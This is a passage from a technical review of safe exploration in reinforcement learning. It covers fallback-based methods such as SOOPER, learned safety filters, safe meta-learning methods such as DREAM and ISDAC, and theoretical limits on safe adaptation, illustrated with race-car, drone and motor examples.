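A policy can perform better than the present one and still fail the switching test because the model is uncertain. SOOPER therefore has to explore for two purposes. It looks for better behaviour among the actions that already pass the test, and it collects data that will let more actions pass. Unlike ActSafe, which does these in separate phases, SOOPER combines them in one objective, which at step t is

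γᵗ · reward + (γᵗ · λ₁ + √(γᵗ) · λ₂) · model uncertainty

The weight λ₁ sets the bonus for exploring, and λ₂ sets the bonus for enlarging the safe set. Both bonuses reward the machine for visiting states where the model is uncertain, but the expansion bonus fades more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the exploration bonus has 13% of its initial weight after 200 steps, while the expansion bonus still has 37%. Uncertainty late in a run matters for expansion because the switching test relies on a prediction of the fallback's whole future path.

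Wendl and colleagues derive formulas for both weights. The formula for λ₂ depends on how close the best policy comes to the budget, which is unknown in advance. On a simulated cart and pole, they scaled the two weights together and found one best setting. Smaller weights left the safe set too small, and larger ones made the learner spend too much time exploring. The choice mattered less with more episodes.

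### The two theorems

SOOPER's first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second theorem limits the total regret over N episodes to the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ is the greatest amount of information that the data could contain about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, regret would grow at the same square-root rate as in the linear problem described earlier. In fact Γ grows with N, and the average regret per episode is certain to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. This holds for very smooth dynamics but may fail for rougher ones.

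Both theorems assume normally distributed noise and a set of plausible models that includes the true one. They also assume known limits on the complexity of the dynamics and on how fast the dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty can change from one state to the next. Finally, they assume that the fallback meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and that its expected cost on the real machine, from every state, is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

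The second part is easy to violate. Suppose the fastest route takes the car straight towards a tyre at 3 m/s and swerves one metre before it. If the fallback takes over at that point and brakes at 2 m/s², the car hits the tyre at about 2.2 m/s. The fallback is safe from the starting line, but from this state it performs worse than the best policy, which steers around the tyre.

The safety proof holds without this second part. Unless the budget allows for the collision, the switching test makes the car brake before it gets that close. But because the car brakes early, SOOPER never learns to swerve, however much data it collects. Wendl and colleagues note that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the fallback can always take over within the budget.

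### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for learning under a cost budget, CRPO and a primal-dual method, starting all four from the same cautious policy. CRPO increases the reward while the estimated cost is within the budget and reduces the cost when it is not. The primal-dual method adds a penalty for cost and raises the penalty while the policy is over budget. Neither of these two guarantees safety during learning, because each corrects a violation only after it appears.

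The first test covered five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The team trained each cautious policy under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length, and then continued training under the true ones. The race car's policy came from a model that ignored the interaction between tyres and ground. To make these policies cautious enough, the team randomly varied the simulator's physical properties and raised the cost where the resulting models disagreed. SOOPER kept the average cost within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within budget.

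In a second test, a simulated robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The team trained the cautious policy on a fixed set of 2 million recorded transitions using MOPO, the pessimistic offline method described earlier. SOOPER then earned more reward than the other three methods and stayed within the budget. In a third test, the controller received three consecutive 64 × 64-pixel greyscale camera images instead of the usual measurements, and had to swing up a pole without moving the cart past its limits. SOOPER stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance.

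To see where the safety came from, the team combined SOOPER's switching test with CRPO. This version was also safe, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward. The switching test therefore seems to provide most of the safety, while the planning model and the bonuses improve performance. SOOPER also stayed within budget when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the theorems do not cover such noise.

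The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car whose controller ran 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. Its starting policy came from a physics simulator. Over five random seeds, SOOPER learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as this policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. A second version started from a cautious policy trained offline on 25,000 transitions from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER improved on this policy too, again within the constraint.

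The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at 2 m/s added four times as much cost as one at 1 m/s. A car could therefore touch a tyre gently and still meet the constraint. Each time step outside the arena also added 1 to the cost. The reported figures are averages over the five seeds, which suits an expected-cost constraint but does not show how bad the worst run was.

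### A filter learned without a safe policy

All the methods so far need a fallback that someone has already designed or trained. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns a safety filter instead. It needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It is "Dyna-style" because it trains on simulated experience from a learned dynamics model.

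The filter splits the range of possible actions at a boundary and allows only one side. For a machine with a single command between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number u in each state. The sign of u sets the allowed side, and its size sets how strict the filter is. If u is 0.25, the filter allows commands of −0.5 or more. If u is 0.75, the minimum is 0.5, so a proposed command of 0.2 becomes 0.5. With several commands, u is a list of numbers and the boundary is a flat surface.

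The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the machine is safe and the model's uncertainty about the next state is low. Leaving this region ends the run with a large penalty. A small penalty for strictness discourages the filter from blocking harmless actions. Once the filter passes a test in the model, the machine collects new data with the filter on. The data enlarge the region where the model's uncertainty is low, so the next filter can allow more actions.

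Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated machines, with ten seeds each. On a cart and pole that had to reach a goal near its physical limits, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed during training. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it earned about as much reward as a standard safe-learning method. On both machines, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three methods it was compared with. However, a model-based method with no safety mechanism earned more reward on both. Progress on the walker also stalled, which the team attributes to the difficulty of enlarging the confident region with many state variables.

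Dyna-SAuR does not need a known-safe policy, but it lacks SOOPER's guarantee. Its safety carries over to the real machine only if the model is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low. The filter also assumes that each command has a proportional effect on the machine, which is often only approximately true.

### When the fallback is too timid

A fallback that earns little reward is not necessarily a problem. Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three fallbacks with different degrees of caution on a simulated navigation task, and it reached the best performance with each of them. A fallback that recovers poorly limits exploration more. If the car's fallback brakes at 2 m/s², it has to take control 2.25 metres before the wall, plus the distance covered in one step. Once the data show that μ is at least 0.48, engineers could let the fallback brake at 4.7 m/s². The car would then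 stop in less than a metre, leaving the learning policy more room. SAILR's theory supports this. Among the safest intervention rules, the one that gives the learning policy the most freedom uses the fallback with the lowest risk of failure, whatever reward it earns.

SAILR's theory also limits the possible loss of performance. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × P

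plus the error left over from training, where P is the probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. If P is 5%, the loss is at most 10, but if P is 50%, the bound is 100 and guarantees nothing. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR comes with no conditions that ensure takeovers become rare. In SOOPER they do become rarer under the theorem's assumptions, because the penalty for uncertainty shrinks as data arrive.

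A fallback can also provide a starting point for learning. In another test, Wendl and colleagues reduced the radius of the goal that a simulated robot had to reach from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as both its fallback and its starting point. SAILR started from the same policy, but its fallback was simple braking, which prevents damage but gives no guidance on how to reach the goal. Both stayed within the budget, but SAILR learned more slowly. Versions of both methods that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

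A fallback that prevents every accident can still stop a machine from finishing its job. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) therefore starts with a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal. At each step, the method chooses between this controller and a faster learned policy in a way that preserves the guarantee. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly is not useful. Its own system first tries to stop safely, then to back up, then to plan again, and finally calls a person.

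### Fallbacks in unfamiliar states

Engineers usually test a known-safe policy in the states it reaches by itself, but a fallback has to start from wherever the learning policy leaves the machine, possibly at high speed or off balance. On the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Daneshmand and colleagues found that 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on another simulated robot. Even so, the Ant fell 43 times less often during training than with a standard learning method and no fallback.

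In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) study humanoid robots doing flips, which a robot cannot stop in mid-air. They train one fallback policy to abandon the flip and land the robot on its feet, and another to fall in a way that protects the head and hands. Both train from states recorded while the flip policy was running under disturbances. At every step, learned predictors estimate whether the flip can continue for a short time without a fall and, if not, whether the landing can. The controller keeps the flip going if it can, otherwise tries to land, and uses the protective fall as a last resort.

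The team tested each policy separately on a simulated Unitree G1 robot, while varying its physical properties at random. These are the success rates as the variation increased:

| Amount of variation | Flip completed | Landed upright after aborting | Head protected in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as much | 86% | 89% | 98% |
| Four times as much | 15% | 62% | 96% |

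The landing policy never failed under standard conditions but failed more than a third of the time when the variation was four times as large, which a test under standard conditions alone would have missed. Ju and colleagues also found that training the predictors on data that started from states where each policy would actually take control affected the switching decision more than the network's design, the length of its history and the choice of sensors combined.

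Practising recovery on the physical robot would provide the right data, but would mean exploring close to failure. *SEVI* trains its recovery policy offline for this reason, and keeps it close to demonstrated corrections.

SOOPER handles unfamiliar states by penalizing uncertainty. If the model's prediction of what the fallback would do from some state is uncertain, Q is high and the fallback takes over before the machine gets there. In practice, SOOPER measures this uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, so it can miss mistakes that the networks share. In a state that the fallback has never visited, the penalty may then be too small and the fallback may take over too late.

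## Why must a meta-policy both adapt well and explore informatively?

SOOPER and the other methods with a fallback learn about one machine at a time, so a car that moves to a new floor has to collect much of its data again. A meta-policy trains on many floors beforehand, usually in simulation, so that it needs only a few measurements on the next one. Those measurements have to show which kind of floor the car is on, and the car then has to adjust its driving to that floor.

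Each skill is of little use without the other. Even a policy that could adapt perfectly can't learn the friction from gentle stops, because they look the same on every floor. A hard stop reveals the friction, but that doesn't help if the policy then drives as before. This makes training difficult, because a new policy has neither skill.

### A test brake on one of two floors

Suppose the small car is equally likely to be on a rough floor or a slippery one. A cautious driving plan scores 6 on both. A plan tuned to one floor scores 10 there and 0 on the other. Before choosing a plan, the car can brake briefly as a test, which lowers its score by 1 and identifies the floor correctly 90% of the time.

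| What the car does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drives cautiously without testing | 6 |
| Guesses the floor without testing | 5 |
| Tests, then follows the result | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Tests, then drives cautiously whatever the result | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The best strategy is to test and then follow the result. But early in training the policy has not yet learned to use the result, so testing lowers its score from 6 to 5, and trial and error trains it to stop testing. It then has no results to train on, so it never learns to use them.

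Let p be the probability that the policy tests, and q the probability that it follows the result when it has one. Otherwise it drives cautiously. The average score is then

6 + p · (3q − 1)

Testing raises the score only if q is above 1/3. The benefit of raising q is proportional to p, so a policy that rarely tests is slow to learn what the results mean. If training changes p and q in small steps, each in proportion to its effect on the score, the score reaches 8 only if p + q starts above 1/3. When both start at 0.1, p falls to zero while q is still about 0.12, and the score stays at 6.

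The trap is smaller when one test result can be used for many runs. Over ten runs on the same floor, testing is worthwhile as soon as q exceeds 1/30. In a single run, even a policy that always follows the test result benefits from testing only if the test is right more than 70% of the time.

### Gradient steps and beliefs

The first widely used methods concentrated on adaptation. MAML, from 2017, looks for starting parameters θ from which a small correction is enough on any task:

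adapted θ = θ − α × gradient of the loss on the new task's data

An outer loop adjusts θ until the adapted policies perform well across the training tasks. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) places MAML among the methods that adapt from a few samples without optimizing how the policy collects them. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) identifies a further weakness, which is that the parameters reflect task uncertainty only indirectly.

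PEARL and VariBAD, both from 2019, maintain an explicit belief about the task. A neural network maps the data collected so far to an estimate of the task and the uncertainty in that estimate. The policy takes this output as an extra input, so it can adapt without changing its parameters.

PEARL draws one task at random from its belief and acts as if that task were the true one, which is called Thompson sampling. In the car example, it would draw a floor, use the best plan for that floor and learn from the score. It would never make a test brake, because the best plan for either floor doesn't include one. VariBAD trains exploration and adaptation together on the final score, so it can represent the strategy worth 8, but training may get stuck on one worth 6.

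### Separate training for each skill

Liu and colleagues avoid the trap with DREAM, which trains exploration and adaptation on separate objectives. DREAM requires an identification number for every training task, which is easy to assign in a simulator.

DREAM first trains a policy to do the task well when it already knows which task it has. A network turns the task's number into a code z, and the policy receives z as an input. Together they maximize

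reward − λ × (information that z contains about the task number)

The second term removes details that do not help, such as the colour of the floor. Since the policy gets z directly, it can learn to drive well on each floor before anything has learned to explore.

A second policy learns to explore. Its reward depends on a decoder, a network that tries to recover z from the measurements so far. At each step the reward is

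log(probability of the correct z after the step) − log(probability before the step) − c

where c is a small charge for taking time. In the car example, the decoder starts at 50% for each floor. A correct test result raises the probability of the true floor to 90%, for a reward of 0.59, and a wrong one lowers it to 10%, for a reward of −1.61. The average is 0.37 before subtracting c. A test brake therefore earns a positive reward as soon as the decoder can read the result, even if the driving policy still ignores it.

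On a new task, the exploration policy acts first and collects measurements. The decoder turns these measurements into a code, and the driving policy uses that code in place of the one it had in training.

Earlier methods with separate objectives could settle on a poor way of exploring. Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's objectives are consistent, meaning that the policies that maximize them also achieve the highest possible reward. On average, the two policies together do as well as a policy that knows the task from the start. The proof assumes a long enough exploration episode and networks flexible enough to represent the solution. It also assumes that a single episode can reveal everything relevant, which generally requires that no action has permanent consequences. Extra exploration episodes can remove the need for this assumption, but only if the machine can start each one afresh,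 which a robot with a broken leg can't do.

The objective also counts only the reward earned after the exploration episode. In the car example, the theorem would guarantee a score of 10, because the car could repeat the test until it was almost certain of the floor. If each test subtracts 1 from the score, repeating it makes the result worse. Three tests and a majority vote identify the floor 97% of the time, but the score is 9.7 − 3 = 6.7, compared with 8 for a single test.

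### How DREAM performed

Liu and colleagues first compared DREAM with RL², a standard method that trains one policy with memory on the final score. In their simplest problem, one action reveals the task and all the others reveal nothing. They prove that DREAM needs fewer samples to find the right way to explore, by a factor that grows at least as fast as

(number of actions)^(number of steps) × (number of tasks)

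With four actions and five steps, the first part alone is 1,024.

The first experiments used a grid world in which four coloured buses led to four corners, and the destinations changed from task to task. The agent had one 20-step episode to explore, then had to reach a given corner quickly. After a million training steps, DREAM had learned to ride all the useful buses while exploring, then take the right one immediately when given a goal. In a version with a map of the destinations, it learned to go and read the map.

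Two end-to-end methods, IMPORT and E-RL², walked to the corner and scored no better than a policy that never explored. VariBAD reached the same score after about three million steps. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best score PEARL's strategy could achieve with a perfect belief. That score also fell short, because a policy given the destinations rides only the bus it needs and gains nothing from reading the map.

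Another version had grey buses that were never useful. Without the penalty on the information in z, DREAM used its exploration on them and scored poorly.

In the hardest test, the agent saw only camera images and had to walk around a barrier to read a sign that named the colour of the object to collect. The right object earned 1 point and the wrong one lost 1. DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign. The end-to-end methods learned to avoid every object, so they scored about zero, staying safe without gathering the information they needed to earn the point.

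All these experiments used three random seeds per method and ran in simulation, where an exploration episode could do no damage. DREAM does not control what happens while it explores.

### One policy that is safe on every task

Several earlier methods added safety to meta-learning. MESA (2021) learns to estimate risk from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour in several environments, then adapts the estimate to a new environment. SEELS learns features for a dynamics model and uses them to plan safe excursions. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) reviews two others. Cho and Sun's 2024 method guarantees that the policy meets its constraint after adapting, but does not address safety during exploration. Xu and Zhu's 2025 method also covers safety during exploration, but assumes the new task is known.

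Ni and Kamgarpour drop that assumption. Their method trains in a simulator, where violations are harmless, and produces a collection of candidate policies and a single safe policy. To build the collection, it samples many tasks, keeps enough of them that nearly every possible task closely resembles a kept one, and finds a near-optimal policy for each kept task. The safe policy meets the constraint on every task with a margin ξ.

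On the real machine, the method picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and mixes it with the safe policy:

mixture = (1 − α) × safe policy + α × candidate

The weight α starts at zero. After each run, the method compares the average reward and safety so far with the values the simulator predicted for this candidate's task. If the difference is too large to be chance, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next. If the results stay consistent with the predictions for long enough, it raises α.

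Suppose each step adds between −1 and 1 to a safety score, later steps count less by a factor γ = 0.9, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total is at least zero. Totals then lie between −10 and 10. If the safe policy scores 2 and the errors left over from training are negligible, the first increase sets α to

2 / (2 + 2/(1 − γ)) = 2/22, or about 9%

Even if the candidate is the worst possible policy, the mixture then scores 0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, which is acceptable. At each later stage, the odds in favour of the candidate grow by half. α reaches about 53% after six more stages and about 93% after twelve.

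The machine draws one of the two policies at the start of each run and follows it to the end. With α at 9%, about one run in eleven uses the candidate, and that run could violate the constraint badly. The guarantee covers only the average over these draws, so it is a form of expected-cost safety. It would suit constraints on wear or energy use better than constraints on crashes.

The evidence also accumulates slowly. With an allowed failure probability of 5% and a limit of 100,000 runs, the rule in the example requires about 12,700 runs of the safe policy before α rises above zero, which is more than any physical robot is likely to complete.

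### How many samples safe adaptation needs

With high probability, every mixture the method uses meets the constraint. The number of samples it needs on the new task is of the order of

C / (ξ² · ε² · (1 − γ)⁵)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy, and C is the number of representative tasks needed to cover nearly all the others. Halving the safety margin ξ therefore quadruples the number of samples. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. For some families of tasks, every method needs about this many samples to find a policy that is both safe and nearly optimal.

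Without meta-training, the best comparable bound replaces C with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and is also larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). So meta-training helps when the possible tasks are few or closely clustered. If ten friction levels cover all the floors a car may meet, C is 10. If load and tyre wear also vary independently, with ten levels each, C is 1,000. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that meta-training helps little when tasks vary widely in many dimensions.

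The test environment was a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent sometimes moved at random. Tasks differed only in the amount of randomness, which was between 0 and 0.5. With little randomness, the best route was a short cut between two dangerous areas, and with more it was a detour along the edge. A policy that was safe at the highest setting was safe at all of them, so the safe policy was easy to find. Over ten test tasks, the new method and three alternatives, including Xu and Zhu's, all stayed within the limit, and the new method had about half the regret of the best alternative.

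The method does little to explore informatively. It picks candidates for their predicted reward, and at first it learns only from the safe policy's average results. If the safe policy scored the same on two different floors, the method could not tell them apart until the candidate had a substantial weight. It also does not handle the case in which no single policy is safe everywhere.

### When safety depends on the belief

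Li and colleagues consider a stricter kind of safety, in which the machine should never enter an unsafe state. They define safety over both the physical state and the belief about the task, because a physical state that is safe for a controller that knows its task can be dangerous for one that does not.

Suppose the balancing robot is leaning and there is a 50% chance that its motor is wired backwards. One strong push in the right direction will save it, and a push in the wrong direction will make it fall. If it pushes now, it survives with probability 0.5. If there is time to first send a tiny test pulse that identifies the wiring correctly 90% of the time, it survives with probability 0.9. The pulse hardly changes the tilt, but it makes the robot safer by improving its estimate of which direction the motor will push.

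Let Q be the probability of staying safe forever after taking a given action in a given state with a given belief. For the best possible policy,

Q(state, belief, action) = g × average of V(next state, updated belief)

V(state, belief) = the highest Q over all actions

Here g is 1 if the present state is safe and 0 otherwise, and the average covers everything the robot might observe next. For the test pulse, either result leads to a belief from which the robot survives with probability 0.9, so Q is 1 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.9. The recursion gives informative actions a higher value whenever the information improves safety, without a separate bonus for exploring.

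Repeating this calculation does not always converge to a single answer, so Li and colleagues add a discount factor γₕ:

Q = (1 − γₕ) · g + γₕ · g × average of V(next state, updated belief)

This version gives the probability of staying safe until the run ends, if each step has a 1 − γₕ chance of being the last. They prove that it has a unique solution and that, for any fixed policy, it approaches the original probability as γₕ approaches 1. The choice of γₕ matters in practice. With γₕ = 0.99, a policy certain to crash at step 300 still gets a safety value of 0.95, because most runs end before then.

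### A learned safety filter on two benchmarks

The exact belief is too complicated to compute for most robots, so the practical algorithm, ISDAC, summarizes it with a network modelled on PEARL's. ISDAC uses one policy to pursue the reward and another to maximize safety. The safety policy takes over for any step in which the proposed action's estimated safety falls below a threshold. Unlike the known-safe policies of the previous section, this fallback is learned, and no theorem covers the trained networks.

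The algorithm also loses part of the recursion's advantage. During training, it draws one guess about the task and uses it to evaluate both the present state and the next, so a test pulse gets no credit for improving the belief.

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three random seeds. In one benchmark, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. In the second, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half the targets were above the limit. The second benchmark had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

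PEARL earned high rewards but violated the limits severely. Adding an expected-cost constraint to PEARL reduced the violations, but they stayed well above zero. ISDAC had almost none and earned competitive rewards on both benchmarks. When the target was below the limit, ISDAC did about as well as PEARL. The comparison leaves out Xu and Zhu's method and two similar ones because the team could not get them to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of data.

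These benchmarks are a weak test of the central idea. The robot's dynamics and speed limit are the same in every task, and only the reward changes, so the robot can stay safe without knowing which task it has. Varying the load or floor between tasks would show whether the belief makes adaptation safer. The benchmarks also require little exploration. Liu and colleagues earlier criticized this type of task because trying different speeds is the best way to explore.

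### Learning to adapt from a first controller's data

The methods described so far train in a simulator that can produce any task and any mistake, but an engineer may have only recordings from a controller that works reasonably well. Richards and colleagues use such recordings to train a controller for a drone in unknown wind.

They fit a separate neural model to each recorded flight, so that each model represents one wind condition. They then simulate an adaptive controller on all the models and adjust it to reduce the average tracking error. The controller has the form

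command = ordinary feedback − A · y(state)

where y is a list of features from a neural network and A holds the weights that adapt in flight. For the simpler of their two drones, the weights change according to

rate of change of A = Γ × tracking error × y(state)

If a gust pushes the drone to the right, the tracking error grows and A changes until the command cancels the push. Training sets the features, the feedback gains and the adaptation rate Γ together.

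This controller never explores deliberately, and it hardly needs to for wind. Any part of the wind's force that disturbs tracking shows up as tracking error, so ordinary flight provides the information the controller needs. By contrast, gentle driving does not reveal a car's maximum grip.

Richards and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two drones that moved in a vertical plane. The recordings came from what they call a "first try" controller, which had no knowledge of the wind. Each flight lasted 30 seconds, and the team trained on between 2 and 50 flights. Wind speeds reached up to 6 m/s in training and up to 9 m/s in the 200 test flights.

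The main comparison was with meta-learning that chooses features for accurate prediction instead of good control. On the drone that could push in every direction, the control-oriented features gave the lowest tracking error whichever feedback gains the team used. Their error stayed about the same from 2 flights to 50, while the prediction-oriented method needed many flights to come close. On the second drone, which had to tilt to push sideways, prediction-oriented features sometimes tracked poorly until the team tuned the gains, which would normally require more trials on the machine. In a double loop with wind that peaked at 8 m/s, the control-oriented drone drifted slightly off course and recovered, while the others strayed much further.

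The prediction-oriented method generalizes a 2021 flight controller by O'Connell and colleagues, a forerunner of Neural-Fly. That controller also learns shared features from past flights and adjusts their weights during flight, but it assumes direct measurements of the external force on the drone, whereas Richards and colleagues need only recorded states and commands.

Their approach gives up exploration and sets no limits on states or commands, which they leave to future work. It also depends on what the recordings cover, so training on more violent manoeuvres would mean relying on the fitted models in conditions where nobody has checked them.

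### Exploring within demonstrated behaviour

Recordings can also teach a policy how to explore, if they contain enough variety. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, train a policy to try different things that a demonstrator might do. In their example, a robot must hand over a cup without knowing which one the person wants. It should try each cup in turn, without waving its arm at random or picking up the same cup again.

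Ordinary imitation reproduces each choice about as often as the demonstrators made it. If they picked up the left cup 95% of the time and the right one 5%, an imitating robot needs 20 attempts on average to try the right one. The robot should instead take its own earlier attempts into account.

To measure how much new ground an attempt covers, Wagenmaker and colleagues use the same matrix Σφφᵀ that measures excitation, with φ now describing the states visited. When there are only a few separate states, their measure reduces to

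coverage = 1 / Σ 1/(visits to the state + λ)

Suppose the two states are "holding the left cup" and "holding the right cup", and λ is 0.1. After one attempt on the left cup, a second attempt gives a coverage of 0.095 if it is also on the left and 0.55 if it is on the right.

During training, the policy receives the current state, a set of earlier states and the coverage achieved by the rest of the demonstration, and it learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. On the robot, the designer asks for high coverage, and the policy chooses the demonstrated actions that usually lead to it. The policy adapts using its record of past attempts, without rewards or further training. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that choosing actions this way is optimal in a simple deterministic setting.

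The exploring policy was tested on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 demonstrations each. When the robot did not know which task to do, this policy found the right one in a third to half as many attempts as ordinary imitation. Adding random noise to the imitated actions also helped the robot find hidden tasks, but made it worse at tasks it had been told to do. The exploring policy improved on ordinary imitation for both kinds of task.

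The team also trained a policy on more than 60,000 demonstrations and ran it on a physical WidowX robot arm, which had five attempts to touch both objects in front of it. The policy succeeded about 40% more often than ordinary imitation or OpenVLA, a general robot policy with roughly 100 times as many parameters, and needed two fewer attempts on average. The test was small, with eight trials per method on each of three object arrangements.

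Staying close to demonstrated behaviour rules out most wild movements but does not guarantee safety, since a grasp that was safe with a plastic cup may break a glass one. The policy also explores new states whether or not they matter to the task, so it could waste attempts, as DREAM did on the grey buses when it had no penalty on irrelevant information.

Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require exploration beyond the demonstrations. A car trained only on demonstrations of gentle stops could vary where and how gently it braked, but it would have no example of the hard stop that reveals the floor's grip.

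## Is there a general rule for balancing exploration and safety?

Every method so far requires someone to choose a number that sets the balance between exploration and safety, such as the weight on information or the risk at which a fallback takes over. For linear systems without safety constraints, an approximate rule is to add random noise to the control inputs with a variance of about 1/√T, where T is the number of time steps. No rule can do as well on every machine with safety constraints, because on some machines there is no safe way to collect enough information, however long they run. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves this and gives a way to recognise such machines.

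### Evidence before commitment

A safe controller has to keep at least one safe continuation under every plausible model. Saligrama calls an action a commitment if it is the first to leave no safe continuation under one of these models. For example, a car driving towards a wall commits when it passes the last point from which it could stop on the slipperiest plausible floor. If the floor is rough, the car can still stop after that point.

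Before the controller commits to an action, it needs evidence against the model under which that action would be dangerous. Measurements taken after the action come too late, so the complete record of a run may identify the correct model perfectly without having helped the decision.

Suppose the probability of a violation must be at most η under every plausible model, and committing always leads to a violation if the dangerous model is true. To commit reliably when the dangerous model is false, the controller needs about ln(1/η) nats of evidence against it. The number of nats is the natural logarithm of the data's probability under the true model divided by their probability under the dangerous one, averaged over possible data. Saligrama usually sets η to 1/T² for a run of T steps, so the controller needs about 2 ln T nats.

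The lower bound on regret compares a favourable model, under which bold behaviour is safe and earns more, with a dangerous one. It has three steps:

1. If the dangerous model is true, the controller commits with probability at most η.
2. Let I be the most evidence any safe controller can collect before committing. With little evidence, the controller must behave similarly under both models. A standard inequality then shows that, if the favourable model is true, the probability of never committing is at least ½e^(−I) − η.
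3. Let G be the reward that a controller can earn only by committing. Every run without a commitment loses at least G, so

regret ≥ G × (½e^(−I) − η)

apart from a correction that is negligible when η is tiny. If G grows in proportion to T while I stays below a fixed limit, regret also grows in proportion to T, as it would for a controller that never learned anything.

### A motor with a limited heat margin

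Saligrama's main example is a device that heats up as it works. Suppose a motor runs for 10,000 rounds. In each round it receives a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. It starts with a heat margin of 2, and each command permanently uses up

wear × u²

of that margin, which must never fall below zero. The wear is 0 if the motor is healthy and 1 if it is worn. After each command the controller reads wear × u plus noise with a variance of 1. It has no thermometer.

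For a motor known to be healthy, the best plan uses the full command in every round and earns 10,000. For a worn motor, the best plan spreads the margin evenly, with a command of about 0.014 in every round, and earns 141. The gap G is therefore about 9,859.

A command of size u uses up u² of the margin under the worn model, and its reading provides u²/2 nats of evidence. The controller can use up at most 2 units of margin before it commits, so it can collect at most 1 nat, whether it issues two full commands or thousands of tiny ones. With η = 1/T², or one in 100 million, it needs about 18.4 nats.

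The formula gives a regret of at least 9,859 × ½e⁻¹, or about 1,800 out of 10,000, but this bound is quite loose. Saligrama's exact version of the second step is harder to evaluate. It shows that a safe controller on a healthy motor must stay within the worn motor's budget in about 93% of runs, which raises the bound to about 9,190. A controller that never learns and always treats the motor as worn has a regret of 9,859, so no safe learning method can do much better.

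A longer run does not help, because over a million rounds the available evidence is still 1 nat while the requirement rises to 27.6. The problem also arises with slightly worn motors. If the worn motor's wear were only 0.04, the controller could safely use larger commands, but the wear would be so hard to detect that all the safe commands together would provide only 0.04 nats. Even the simple bound then gives a regret of about 4,460.

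Saligrama also proves that regret grows in proportion to T for some linear systems with a quadratic cost. Random noise works well for this type of problem when there are no constraints. In one of these systems, two actuators have the same effect on the state, but one of them uses up a hidden margin. The controller does not know which one, and even exact measurements of the state do not help it find out.

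### Changing the experiment

When the available evidence has a fixed limit, a better estimation method can't remove the problem, so engineers have to change the machine, its sensors or the task.

If the heat margin recovered by 0.01 per round, the available evidence would be 1 nat plus 0.005 nats per round. The controller could stay cautious for about 3,500 rounds, until the evidence reached 18.4 nats, and then use the full command. It would lose about a third of the possible reward instead of nearly all of it.

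A thermometer would help much more because it can show the effect of past commands, while the existing sensor gives information only while the motor is working. Suppose the controller uses up half of the worn motor's margin and then stops the motor. The remaining margin is 2 if the motor is healthy and 1 if it is worn. If each thermometer reading has a noise variance of 1, it adds half a nat of evidence, so about 37 readings are enough.

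In other tasks, partial knowledge is useful. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is drifting towards its limit, and the controller can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. It then chooses which components to protect, and its reward per round is 1 divided by the number it protects. Protecting all eight gives an average reward of 0.16 over the whole run. By ruling out components only on very strong evidence, the controller narrowed the eight candidates to 3.6 on average and more than doubled its reward, to 0.39, even though it identified a single component in only 11% of runs. A controller that knew the faulty component from the start would have received 1.

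### When the safe manoeuvre is also informative

Braking gives the opposite result if slipping does no harm. Suppose a car repeatedly approaches a wall. It chooses its speed 50 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can. The aim is to enter as fast as possible without hitting the wall. Engineers know that the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², and the true figure is 8. The highest safe entry speed is

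√(2 × 50 × braking)

so the car starts at 20 m/s and could eventually reach 28.3 m/s. Braking hard is both the safest action and the one that reveals how strong the brakes are. The car can repeat it as often as necessary, because each approach starts from the same position and uses up nothing.

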